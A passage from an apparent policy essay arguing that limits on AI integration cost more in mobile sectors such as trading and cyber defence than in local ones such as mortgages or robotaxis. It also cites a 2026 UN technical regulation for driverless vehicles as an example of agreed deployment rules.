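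The objection is weaker for many limits on integration. If Britain took three years to automate its mortgage lending and another country took one, British borrowers would pay somewhat more for a while, but the other country's banks wouldn't take over the British mortgage market. A robotaxi in Shanghai doesn't compete for passengers in Las Vegas. The objection is stronger for trading, because a firm facing a cap on AI agents in London could move its trading desk to another financial centre within months. It is also stronger for cyber defence, since the attackers may be abroad and under no limit.

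Countries can also agree on rules for deployed AI while they compete to develop it. In June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global technical regulation for driverless vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain. The regulation is meant to give countries common tests of the vehicles' performance, which a staged rollout needs, but each country would have to decide how many vehicles to allow after each test. NHTSA would still have to write the regulation into American rules.
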